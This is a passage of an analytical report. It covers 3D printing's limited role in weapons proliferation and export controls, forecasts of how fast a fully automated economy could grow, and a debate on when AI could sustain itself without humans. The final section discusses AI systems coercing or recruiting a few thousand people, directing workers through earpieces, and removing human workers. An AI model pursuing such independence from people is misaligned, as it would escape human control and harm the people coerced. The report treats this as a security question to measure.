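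Making parts faster shortens a weapons programme only if the wait for parts is delaying it. Suppose a country needs eight years to produce nuclear material and four to develop the rest of the weapon, and works on both at once. If printing cuts the four years to two, the programme still takes eight. But if printing speeds up construction of the plant that produces the material, the whole programme could finish sooner.

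For this reason, most of the attention goes to enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable in most reactors or in a weapon. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Additive Manufacturing Fact Sheet* (2023) identifies enrichment and better missiles as the main concern, rather than wider access to nuclear weapons technology as such.

An individual has almost none of the government's resources. Most home printers work only in plastic. Suckau puts the price of most professional machines between €20,000 and €100,000. A determined person might be able to afford one, but would still lack nuclear material, a plant to produce it and a team of specialists. Most terrorist groups, even well-funded ones, lack these too.

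### Missiles

Printing is closer to practical use in missiles, because established manufacturers already want it. The American company Raytheon is often said to have printed 80 percent of a guided missile. Grand-Clément and Selmer Reinertsen note that most other examples of printing in missiles are individual parts. As with the RepRap, the remaining 20 percent may be the hardest to make.

Suckau reports that demand for missiles to supply Ukraine and Israel has encouraged American companies to test printed engine parts, but the companies had not published the results by late 2025. If printing works well, it will first help countries that already have a missile industry to produce more missiles.

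Concerns about quality may also hold missile makers back less than aircraft makers. A missile has no pilot to kill if it fails, and armed forces accept more risk with unmanned equipment, especially in wartime. The US Department of Defense has already relaxed its requirements for printed drone parts. A government that accepted that some of its missiles would fail could skip some of the expensive testing, though probably not for missiles carrying nuclear warheads, because it would have few warheads.

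A missile is a weapon of mass destruction only if it carries a nuclear, chemical or biological warhead. 3D printing could therefore make an existing arsenal of these weapons more dangerous without helping anyone acquire one.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The harm from a chemical or biological weapon comes mainly from the poison or the pathogen, which an ordinary 3D printer cannot make. Printing could at most help with equipment. Pathogens copy themselves, so an attacker who had a dangerous one would not need a factory to multiply it. The hard part is obtaining or creating the pathogen and handling it safely.

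A 2019 SIPRI report examined how 3D printing, AI and laboratory robots could affect biological weapons. Its lead author, Kolja Brockmann, said each could make these weapons easier to develop, produce and use, according to Defense Daily's *Emerging technologies pose challenges to the control of biological weapons* (2019). He gave robots as an example of a large gain, because they could speed up the repeated design and testing of biological material. 3D printing seems the least worrying of the three, since biological knowledge and laboratory work don't depend on it.

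According to 3D Printing Industry's summary, the report recommended closer monitoring of new technology, more awareness of the risks and self-regulation by companies. These mild measures fit a risk that was still mostly in the future.

### Export controls on printers

Several groups of countries keep common lists of goods that need an export licence. Many of these goods are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The table summarises how four of these groups treat 3D printing, based on Grand-Clément and Selmer Reinertsen.

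| Arrangement | Members | Treatment of 3D printing |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement, on conventional arms and dual-use goods | 42 countries | Lists some advanced printers and materials, and covers related files and technical help |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 35 countries | Does not name printing, but covers equipment specially designed to make listed items, and related technology |
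| EU Dual-Use Regulation | EU member states | Lists metal printers and materials, and covers files and technical help |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 118 countries | Covers transfers of weapons and parts however they were made, but not files or manufacturing |

The first three also have "catch-all" rules, which let a government control an unlisted item if it could contribute to weapons of mass destruction or, for the missile regime, to the means of delivering them. The rules are useful for a versatile machine like a printer, but an official has to suspect the buyer first.

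Controls on 3D printing have tightened since 2022. That year, Cannon, Biegalski and Erickson wrote in *Additive manufacturing* that very few controls applied to printing in the nuclear industry, and called such printing an unmanaged route to proliferation. In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added metal printers to its export control list (*Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions*). Officials will normally approve exports to close allies and refuse exports to China and Russia.

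The EU followed in November 2025 with export controls on metal printing systems and some of their materials, as the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) explains. In September 2026 it announced controls on printers for energetic materials, such as explosives and propellants, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). These controls took effect on 20 November, AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) reports.

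The EU acted partly because members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which include Russia, have trouble agreeing on new controls. Russia has blocked updates, so the EU put some of the blocked items on its own list, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* (2025). This closes a gap in Europe, but it also means exporters face different rules in different countries, and a buyer can look for the country with the weakest rules.

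### Where enforcement is weak

The experts whom UNIDIR (2026) brought together in February considered files the biggest gap. A company can break the law by sending a build file to a partner abroad during ordinary business. Governments disagree on how the rules apply to such transfers and whether they cover files stored on a foreign server. Many also lack the digital investigators and specialised lawyers needed to prove a case in court. Prosecution is possible, however. Grand-Clément and Selmer Reinertsen mention a printing company that authorities caught sending technical data to several countries without permission.

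Firms that print to order may make a military part without recognising it. Some are new to defence work and do not know that they need to check their customers. A buyer could also divide an order among several firms so that none of them sees the whole design.

The export control lists leave out cheaper printers because schools and businesses use them for harmless work. This omission makes sense for nuclear weapons, since cheaper printers are of little use in making them, but less sense for drones. Once an advanced printer is inside a country under sanctions, export officers cannot inspect what it makes, because the products do not have to cross a border. They can still watch for purchases of material, spare parts and servicing.

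Software could in theory block dangerous files, as New York and California want it to do for guns. Grand-Clément and Selmer Reinertsen suggest exploring this, along with digital watermarks that would help investigators trace a file. This approach has a drawback for nuclear parts, because the software's library of secret designs would be worth stealing.

### Help from AI

AI could weaken one of the sceptics' main arguments, that the necessary skills are scarce. Participants in the UNIDIR meeting said that AI was making it easier to work with printing materials, machines and software, and that this would also make activity harder to trace. Grand-Clément and Selmer Reinertsen expect AI to help at every stage, by proposing designs, simulating how a part will perform and spotting defects. Suckau describes research on machine learning that monitors a part as it prints, which could reduce the need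 to test parts by destroying them.

The two UNIDIR publications cover conventional weapons and date from the first half of 2026. AI has improved since then, so they may understate how much it can help. But someone still has to print and test parts to learn how the material behaves.

A government would gain the most from AI advice, because it could combine that advice with laboratories, materials and staff. If AI let a small team do the work of a large one, fewer people could reveal a secret programme. This makes Volpe and Kroenig's warning more plausible now than in 2015.

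AI advice about printing would help an individual much less with nuclear weapons, since it does not provide nuclear material. Biological weapons depend more on knowledge and less on heavy industry. AI could therefore increase the danger from a small group, but mainly by helping with the biology, whether or not the group owned a printer.

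## How fast a fully automated industry could copy itself

In recent forecasts about AI, the replicator is usually a network of mines, power stations, steelworks and factories that together make everything needed to build more of each, rather than a single machine that copies itself. In Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar explain that an individual robot probably could not copy itself, but that many kinds of machine in a set of factories could do it together.

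Forecasters start from the whole economy because it already makes almost everything it would need to copy itself, except workers, whose numbers grow slowly. If robots and AI systems could do all the work, factories could produce their own labour too. An automated economy on Earth could grow out of existing industry, so it wouldn't have to fit into 100 tons, as the design by NASA's 1980 team did.

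Davidson and Hadshar use the term "industrial explosion" for accelerating growth in physical production once machines do all the work of building more machines. The danger depends heavily on how fast production grows. Physical output now doubles every few decades, which gives governments time to react. They would have far less time if it doubled every year.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

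The first stage needs no new robots. AI systems would watch manual workers through cameras and microphones, advise them as they worked, and plan production for whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double the output of each worker and that better-run firms could then triple it. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI might double the manual workforce. Together, these gains would raise total output roughly tenfold. This seems generous, because equipment also limits output, as furnaces do in a steelworks.

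In the second stage, robots gradually replace human workers until AI-directed factories can build more robots and factories without people. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar expect fully automated factories to double it much faster, and to speed up as robots become cheaper to make.

Davidson and Hadshar use experience curves, which relate a product's cost to how much of it people have made. In the economy as a whole, cumulative production has to double about three times for costs to halve. If the first three doublings of the robot population took a year each, the next three would take six months each, and the three after that would take three months each. The population would grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years, compared with nine years at a constant rate. They think it could take anywhere from one to five doublings for the doubling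 time to halve.

The third stage is nanotechnology. Small things are generally quicker to build than large ones, so designers would have reason to keep shrinking the machines. Davidson and Hadshar use animals with brains to estimate a rough speed limit. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and Davidson and Hadshar suggest that robots might eventually do the same. Animals show that such speeds are physically possible, but they eat ready-made food, whereas an automated industry would also have to build its own power stations.

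### Two estimates of about one year

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time at the start of the second stage in two ways, both of which assume today's machinery and plenty of AI systems able to control it.

One estimate compares American manufacturing's annual output with the value of its buildings and equipment. It gives $2.6 billion of output and $5.4 billion of capital in 2022, citing the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, but both figures must be trillions. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses the same agency's data and puts all private plant and equipment in the United States at about $27 trillion. Manufacturing capital of $5.4 billion would be only one five-thousandth of that.

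The slip does not affect the result, because the ratio is the same in billions or trillions. Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar then argue that factories running day and night would more than make up for the cost of labour, and that better management by AI could make them two to four times as productive. Their final estimate is a doubling time of a year or less.

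The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes the robot is made in an existing factory. Doubling the robot population every few months would mean building new factories in weeks, at enormous cost, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then cut it to about a year because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

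The note gives less weight to the robot estimate and describes itself as rough. Its appendix ends with the estimate that early doubling times would probably be "on the order of a few years", which is longer than the one year in the main text. Another weakness of the manufacturing estimate is that factories depend on mines, power stations and roads, some of which need far more capital for each dollar of output.

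### Binder's input-output model

Binder's model includes these other industries by using input-output tables, the official statistics on what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder (2026) recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

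The central condition is that each industry's output must cover three uses:

x ≥ Ax + (g + δ)Kx

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. A gives the goods that each industry uses up per dollar of its output, such as the steel in a car. K gives the buildings and equipment that each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. This capital wears out at rate δ, and the economy grows at rate g. Ax is therefore the output that goes into making other goods, δKx replaces worn-out capital, and gKx is new capital. Nothing is left for people to consume, so the largest g that satisfies the condition is an upper limit on the growth rate.

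An economy with a single industry shows how this works. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up $0.50 of inputs and needs $1 of capital, and that 8 percent of the capital wears out each year. Then

1 = 0.50 + (g + 0.08) × 1

and g is 0.42 a year. Growth is continuous, so the doubling time is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.42. That is 1.65 years.

Working hours have a large effect on Binder's results. If the same machines run for twice as many hours, each dollar of output needs only $0.50 of capital, g rises to 0.92, and the doubling time falls to nine months. This assumes, as Binder mostly does, that machines wear out with age rather than use.

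With many industries, the growth rate also depends on the mix. An economy with plenty of steel but too few machine tools cannot use all its steel. Binder's model calculates the mix that lets every industry grow at the same, highest possible rate. This rate is called the von Neumann growth rate, after John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it and also designed the kinematic machine.

Binder applies the method to 398 American industries, using tables for 2017, the latest year with this much detail. He adds public roads, water systems and power plants to the capital that industry needs. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from its present 1.1 percent of output to 17 percent, construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent, and basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent.

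He then replaces the workers with robots and AI. A robot body costs $30,000 in his central case and does the work of about four people, because it hardly ever stops. The AI that controls it runs in a data centre, where $425,000 of equipment replaces about 130 workers. With factories running around the clock except for maintenance, the economy grows at a rate of 0.788 a year and doubles in about ten and a half months. The rate would be 0.85 if robots and computing were free, so the cost of machine labour slows growth only a little.

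Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries using less detailed data, assuming free labour and present working hours. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data he considers unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The United States, at 0.54, matches the average, so the result is not peculiar to American statistics.

### Costs, shortages and delays

The table shows how Binder's central result changes under less favourable assumptions. Each row changes only what it describes, except the last two, which combine several changes.

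| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| Mining, oil and gas need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Mining, oil and gas need five times as much capital | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Delays of a year for buildings and three months for equipment | 0.57 | 1.2 |
| All energy from nuclear power, at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 |
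| All energy from solar power with four hours of storage, at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| Twice the mining capital, with delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Metals are a minor problem. As mines use up the best ore, they must dig and crush more rock for each ton of metal. The copper content of ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent now, and Binder estimates that an economy ten times today's size would need over three times as much mining capital for each ton of copper. But mining is a small part of the economy, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

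Oil is scarcer. People have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and Binder estimates that building an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. An economy that doubled every year would reach that size in two years. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

Construction time matters because materials in an unfinished factory produce nothing while the rest of the economy grows. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most large factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish one in three to six months. On average, materials sit idle for about half the construction time, since builders do not use them all on the first day.

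How much people would consume is the least certain of these assumptions. The last row uses a standard economic model of how people weigh present comfort against future wealth, in which a little under half of the potential growth goes to consumption. In his August article, Binder gives a similar doubling time of 20 months if the economy reinvests half its output.

The combined rows understate how much giving up fossil fuels would slow growth. Binder doubles the capital needed for mining, oil and gas partly to represent that change, which lowers the growth rate only to 0.70, while his separate calculations for solar and nuclear power give 0.45 and 0.50. If delays and consumption reduced the solar figure by the same proportions as in the table, growth would be about 0.38 a year before consumption and 0.21 after it, with doubling times of roughly 1.8 and 3.4 years. This adjustment is crude, but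 it suggests that with today's methods and without fossil fuels, a doubling time of two to three years is more realistic than one year.

### Starting from today's economy

These rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States makes too many consumer goods and services, and not enough machinery, to start growing that fast immediately. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift across 71 broad industries. Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest because they are already large and need a lot of equipment.

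Because everything needs energy, Binder treats the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size. If people keep consuming as much as they do now and new equipment works immediately, that output doubles in 2.4 years. If the economy reinvests half its output and new equipment takes six months to start working, utility output takes 4.3 years to double, then only another 2.3 years to double again.

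Binder also considers a much smaller start, in which investors put a fixed share of national output into a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in roughly five years if they invest 13 percent, about what the United States now spends on buildings and equipment, and in about twelve years if they invest 0.1 percent.

For the United States, 0.1 percent of GDP is around $30 billion a year. A large company could afford that, and for most of the twelve years the automated sector would be a small part of the economy. The sector would be hard to hide, because it would need its own mines and power stations, but regulators might see no reason to act until it was very large.

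Individual products have grown at similar speeds. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled in number about every two years during their booms, according to Davidson and Hadshar, and Ukraine's drone output has doubled about every 13 months. These examples make a fast start more believable, but they do not show that a whole economy can keep growing that fast. A drone maker can take workers, batteries and electricity from a much larger economy, but a whole economy that is doubling has no outside supply to take them from.

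### Methods that suit machines

Binder's main model changes only who does the work. In practice, owners would also redesign production. A mine without people needs no offices or canteen, and its trucks need no cabs. A poorly run factory could copy the methods of the best one. Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. A machine that lasts 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year, because by the time it wore out, it would be a negligible part of an economy a billion times larger.

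Binder also finds that older production methods could allow faster growth. Since 1947, American industry has replaced workers with expensive machinery, which ties up more capital for each ton of steel. If labour were free, the economy of 1947 could multiply more than twice as fast as the present one. With cheap robots to supply the labour, it might therefore make sense to build steelworks as in 1947, with more labour and less equipment.

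Combining these changes, he estimates a maximum rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. This estimate is less reliable than his central case. Removing offices is an obvious saving, but he has to guess how far engineers could reduce the weight and cost of machines. Old and new factories also make different things, and modern electronics need purer materials than a 1947 factory could produce.

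### Energy as a limit

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder looks for the industry that would limit growth the most. He calculates how long each industry would need to produce enough to replace its own equipment and everything its suppliers use. If this payback time is T years, the economy cannot grow faster than 1/T a year.

With the present mix of energy sources, oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time of the main industries, at about 40 days. If that were the only limit, the economy could grow at a rate of 9 per year. Instead, the whole economy would grow at only 1.15 per year, even without the offices and other equipment that serve human workers, because every industry has to supply all the others as well as itself. If energy cost nothing, the rate would rise only to about 1.5.

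Relying on solar power would limit growth much more tightly. Power generation would have a payback time of 1.57 years, so the economy could not grow at a rate above 0.64 a year. Binder's model gives a rate of 0.48 a year once it includes everything else.

Better solar panels might ease this limit. In a discussion of *The Industrial Explosion* on the web forum LessWrong, one reader pointed to the time panels take to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Another replied that this time reflects current technology, and that duckweed, a small water plant, can double in a day or two. Binder agrees that biology can be very fast, but notes that algae cannot generate electricity or hold up a building.

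He therefore designed a solar power system meant to last one year instead of 25. It uses aluminium cables, iron-air batteries and extremely thin panels covered with plastic film. Counting the factories that make these parts and the time needed to build them, the system could double in 9 to 23 days, depending on how far the power has to travel and whether the system includes storage.

Nobody has built such a system, and its perovskite panels are not yet in large-scale production. The calculation shows that known physics would allow a power supply to grow much faster than any present one, but it does not cover whether production of robots, vehicles and chips could keep pace. Binder acknowledges that these have longer supply chains and might limit growth more than energy does. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would also run out at about 100 terawatts, roughly five times the world's present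 energy use, although seawater contains more iodine and other panel designs might avoid caesium.

Waste heat would limit the use of nuclear power and fossil fuels. The world uses about 18 terawatts. If this doubled every year, it would reach about 10¹⁶ watts in nine years. By the figures Freitas used for nanoscale replicators, that much extra heat would warm the Earth's surface by about four degrees. Solar power would add less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway.

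### Chips as a limit

The most detailed objection comes from the chip industry. In *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States expects that if AI could do all office work at ten times human speed, the capacity to make advanced chips would grow by about 17 or 18 percent a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14 percent. At that rate, capacity would double in a little over four years.

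Much of the delay is physical. A leading chip factory costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. It needs lithography machines that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each machine costs about $300 million, and buyers wait 12 to 18 months. ASML depends on specialised suppliers that would also have to expand.

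A new factory then needs a period of trial and error before its chips work. Silicon wafers go through thousands of steps, which can take months, and a small change in an early step may cause defects hundreds of steps later. AI could find the cause of a defect faster, but it would still have to wait for the next batch to test a fix. The engineer thinks humanoid robots would add little, because machines already do nearly all the work in these factories except repairs.

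If the rest of the economy doubled every year while the output of advanced chips grew by 18 percent, then after five years everything else would have grown 32-fold and chip output only 2.3-fold. Each robot would have about a fourteenth as much new computing capacity as at the start. Software might become efficient enough to compensate, but only if it improved very quickly.

Binder replies that chips and data centres are a small part of what the economy he describes needs, so it could afford to spend far more on them. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, that economy would double in a year and a half. Investors can also build extra capacity in advance in an industry with long delays.

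This reply answers an objection about cost better than one about time. Binder's capital figures cover only about 70 broad industries, so chip plants in his model need no more capital for their output than the electronics industry as a whole. He also bases the amount of computing needed to replace a person on an estimate of the brain's computing power whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, far more than the tenfold increase he tests. He accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher would slow growth considerably, but expects such costs to fall quickly.

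The engineer's forecast has weaknesses too. It covers only two or three years, and the engineer calls the main figure a guess based on experience. It also assumes that the companies stay much as they are. A country that put a tenth of its output into copying ASML's suppliers might do much better than the forecast, and many machines could use older kinds of chip that are easier to make. Chips are therefore more likely to slow the early doublings than to stop growth. Chip production also gives early warning, because factory construction and equipment orders are visible years before the chips arrive.

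### Demand and the jobs that remain

Binder argues that bringing everyone in the world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which would justify a little over three doublings. This is his reply to critics who doubt that anyone would want so many goods. He expects competition between companies and countries to keep growth going after that. If two countries start out equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much after two years. Avoiding such a gap is a plausible motive for states that fear each other, but later growth would then depend more on politics than on what people want to buy.

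Another objection is that some tasks may resist automation. The economists Jones and Tonetti model the economy as a chain with "weak links", in which every task is essential. Total output then stays finite even if the supply of some tasks is infinite, because the slowest tasks limit it.

Binder replies that people whose jobs disappear can move to the tasks that remain. If humans still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, and by then engineers will probably have automated the rest. He also points out that only the tasks involved in making things matter here, so robot factories could keep growing even if people always prefer human singers and babysitters.

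The 20-fold figure assumes that workers are interchangeable. If the remaining task were repairing lithography machines, millions of unemployed drivers and clerks could not help much until they had trained for it, so growth would reach its limit well before 20-fold. But even if growth stopped at 20-fold, that much more physical production would change the world enormously.

### What is possible and what is likely

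Most economists expect far slower growth. Binder mentions one widely cited forecast in which AI adds about 1 percent to American GDP over a decade. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* says researchers usually define explosive growth as 30 percent a year, which would double the world economy every two to three years. It describes two well-known reports on the subject as useful thought experiments with limited methods. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, the economist Matt Clancy gives it some chance but notes that earlier transformative technologies did not produce it.

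Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. GDP counts goods at their prices, and if machines made goods extremely cheap, physical output could grow much faster than GDP. Binder measures only physical output, which he thinks is a better guide to military power and living standards.

The larger disagreement is about automation. The low forecasts generally assume that AI takes over a limited share of tasks. Binder argues that this amounts to predicting that full automation will not happen, which is a claim about technology, not economics. He is right that the forecasts do not refute his model. But the model assumes that machines can do all the work, so it does not show that the forecasts are wrong either.

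Vasco Grilo made this point when he reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on a web forum. He thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion is possible but established "very little about its likelihood".

The model is well supported as a claim about what is possible. It rests on detailed records of existing factories, and apart from the most extreme increases in fuel costs, no single shortage or delay that Binder tests lengthens the doubling time much beyond two years. Its biggest gap is that it doesn't model the chip industry in detail. Once chips, clean energy and consumption are included, two to four years seems a reasonable range for early doublings with present methods. Better methods could shorten this later.

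The likelihood of an industrial explosion depends much more on what people decide. Binder expects slow adoption to delay one by a few years at most. He also thinks regulation would fail in the end, because an automated economy could grow almost anywhere, and any country that allowed it would become vastly richer than those that did not.

That argument underestimates how much a newcomer would have to import. Binder's model treats the United States as an economy that makes everything it uses, but no country now makes all its own advanced chips and the machines that produce them. A small country that welcomed the robots would depend on a few foreign suppliers for years, as Ukraine's drone makers depend on China. Governments that controlled those supplies could slow the country down considerably. They would have much less influence over a country that had already built its own chip industry,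 or over a group of large countries that went ahead together.

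## Whether an AI could run that industry without people

Estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow assume that machines can do every job in it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, has tried to work out what that would take and when it might happen. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) describes a population of AI systems, along with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if all humans suddenly died.

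Such a system would have complete closure, supplying even its own labour. Cotra explains that the AIs would have to maintain and eventually replace the power grid, data centres and chips just to stay switched on. They could run some extra copies of themselves on the same hardware by writing more efficient software. To make more copies after that, they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Over longer periods, they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with their own pollution.

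Under this definition, an AI needs more than intelligence to be self-sufficient. An AI that knew how to run every power station would not qualify if people were still running them and there were too few robots to take over. Cotra expects no more than a couple of years to pass between an AI having the knowledge and becoming self-sufficient, because AI companies and chip makers would rush to automate.

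### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree by decades about when AI will be self-sufficient in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk magazine. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

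Cotra and Lee differ partly over a route that does not depend on ordinary robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves, much like the nanoscale replicators Drexler imagined. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find some such method but thinks it could take decades.

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three thresholds for automating an industry:

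- Adequacy: machines can produce something without people, even if output collapses.
- Parity: removing the AI would slow the industry more than removing the people.
- Supremacy: removing the people would raise output. Chess has reached this point, since human partners no longer help the best programs.

Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years and supremacy about three years later. AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants, would follow once the resulting systems had learned physical skills and people had built enough machines for them to operate.

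Self-sufficiency requires far less than supremacy in AI production. If people disappeared and chip output fell to 1 percent of its present level, most data centres would eventually wear out, but a much smaller AI population might survive. It would have to make chips, robots and power equipment at least as fast as they broke down. Self-sufficiency therefore requires slightly more than adequacy, since an industry can produce something every year and still shrink.

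### Hands and breakdowns

Cotra thinks robots are not yet very useful mainly because their control software is poor. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. This is hard for a robot, while dancing is fairly easy, though it looks harder. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers don't have the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they lack the data to train a robot in the same skills.

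Binder, whose growth model the previous section described, agrees with Cotra. He points out that people with split-hook artificial hands, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, can farm and weld. Human operators have also used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. These examples are good evidence that crude hands can do a lot under intelligent control, but weaker evidence that they could repair a chip-making machine. However, robots could redesign much of their equipment to suit their grippers. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if the machines around them had bigger knobs.

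Reliability may be the harder problem. Lee gives the example of Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches. They worked well when he saw them six years earlier, and they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects maintenance costs and thin profits slowed their spread. He thinks a humanoid robot that needed a new elbow motor every week would not be worth buying.

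The effect of breakdowns on self-sufficiency depends on how much work each repair takes. Suppose each robot works for 160 hours between breakdowns. If another robot can fix it in eight hours, repairs use 5 percent of all robot labour. If a repair takes 80 hours, including the work of making the spare parts, repairs use half. At 160 hours, the robots would do nothing but repair one another. An AI could use robots too unreliable for any company to buy, but only if repairs left enough labour for other work.

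### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that aren't in any textbook, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. An AI that got rid of these people too early would have the same problem.

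Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge before anything goes wrong, since chip production cannot keep up with demand. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the missing details by experiment, though it would do the job badly at first.

Lee doubts that automating the workers would be as profitable as Cotra expects, because he assumes that machines already do most of the routine work. The Samsung engineer's account supports this assumption, describing factories that need people for little except repairs. But unwritten knowledge matters most in repairs, so companies that want more factories would still benefit from recording it. Cotra's second reply also has a drawback, because wafers can take months to pass through a factory, and an AI learning by trial and error would have to keep everything else running while it waited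 for results. A large stock of spare chips would help.

### How many people an AI would need

Many of the jobs that still need people are in widely scattered places. Lee mentions mining, logging, replacing cables on telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect fibre. A robot might do 99 percent of such a job, but somebody has to be there for the rest. For example, if an AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, there must be a person at that mine.

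The number of people needed depends heavily on how close they have to be to the sites. If 100,000 sites each need a person for 1 percent of the time, the work adds up to 1,000 full-time jobs. But if each site needs somebody nearby, it takes 100,000 people, or several times as many to cover nights and holidays.

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are now needed to keep the present AI population going. She thinks that number could fall to thousands of people working alongside millions of robots. These people might need no special training, because an AI could watch through cameras on their heads and tell them what to do through earpieces. Lee agrees that an AI could direct a society in this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, but he thinks it would need tens of millions of people, and he hopes people would refuse.

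Lee's total may be too high because he counts the tasks of a whole modern economy, and an AI would need farms, schools and most shops only to support its human workers. But Collier pointed out that the chip and energy industries are hard to separate from everything that supplies them. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how many people it depends on. That number matters for security because coercing or recruiting a few thousand people is much easier than controlling tens of millions.

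### Humanoid robots in 2026

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The number is rising rapidly. Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installations in 2025 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*) and more than 38,000 robots in the first nine months of 2026 (Vedomosti, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026). It expects over 50,000 by the end of 2026, about three times the 2025 figure (Counterpoint Research, 2026).

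Other counts of humanoid robot shipments differ widely. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100, 22,000 and more than 30,000, while *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports a Chinese industry body's figure of over 40,000. Much of the gap probably comes from whether small robots are counted. The Chinese company UBTECH says it sold 16,123 humanoids in that period, only 921 of them full-size, while Counterpoint credits it with about 1,000.

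If annual output doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026, manufacturers would have shipped about 51 million humanoids by the end of 2035. That is about half of the 100 million at the low end of Lee's estimate for replacing human workers, so Cotra's ten years would be conceivable judging only by the number of robots. Industry forecasters expect slower growth. The market research firm IDC (2026) predicts shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030, and Fortune (2026) cites a forecast of more than a million a year by the early 2030s.

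Most of the humanoid robots also do little that would help an AI survive. Yang (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*, reports that over 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of the year went into entertainment, education, research and collecting training data. Another 19 percent guided visitors or helped customers. About 4,000 went into manufacturing (13 percent) and logistics (5 percent). By comparison, China made 556,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2025, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China.

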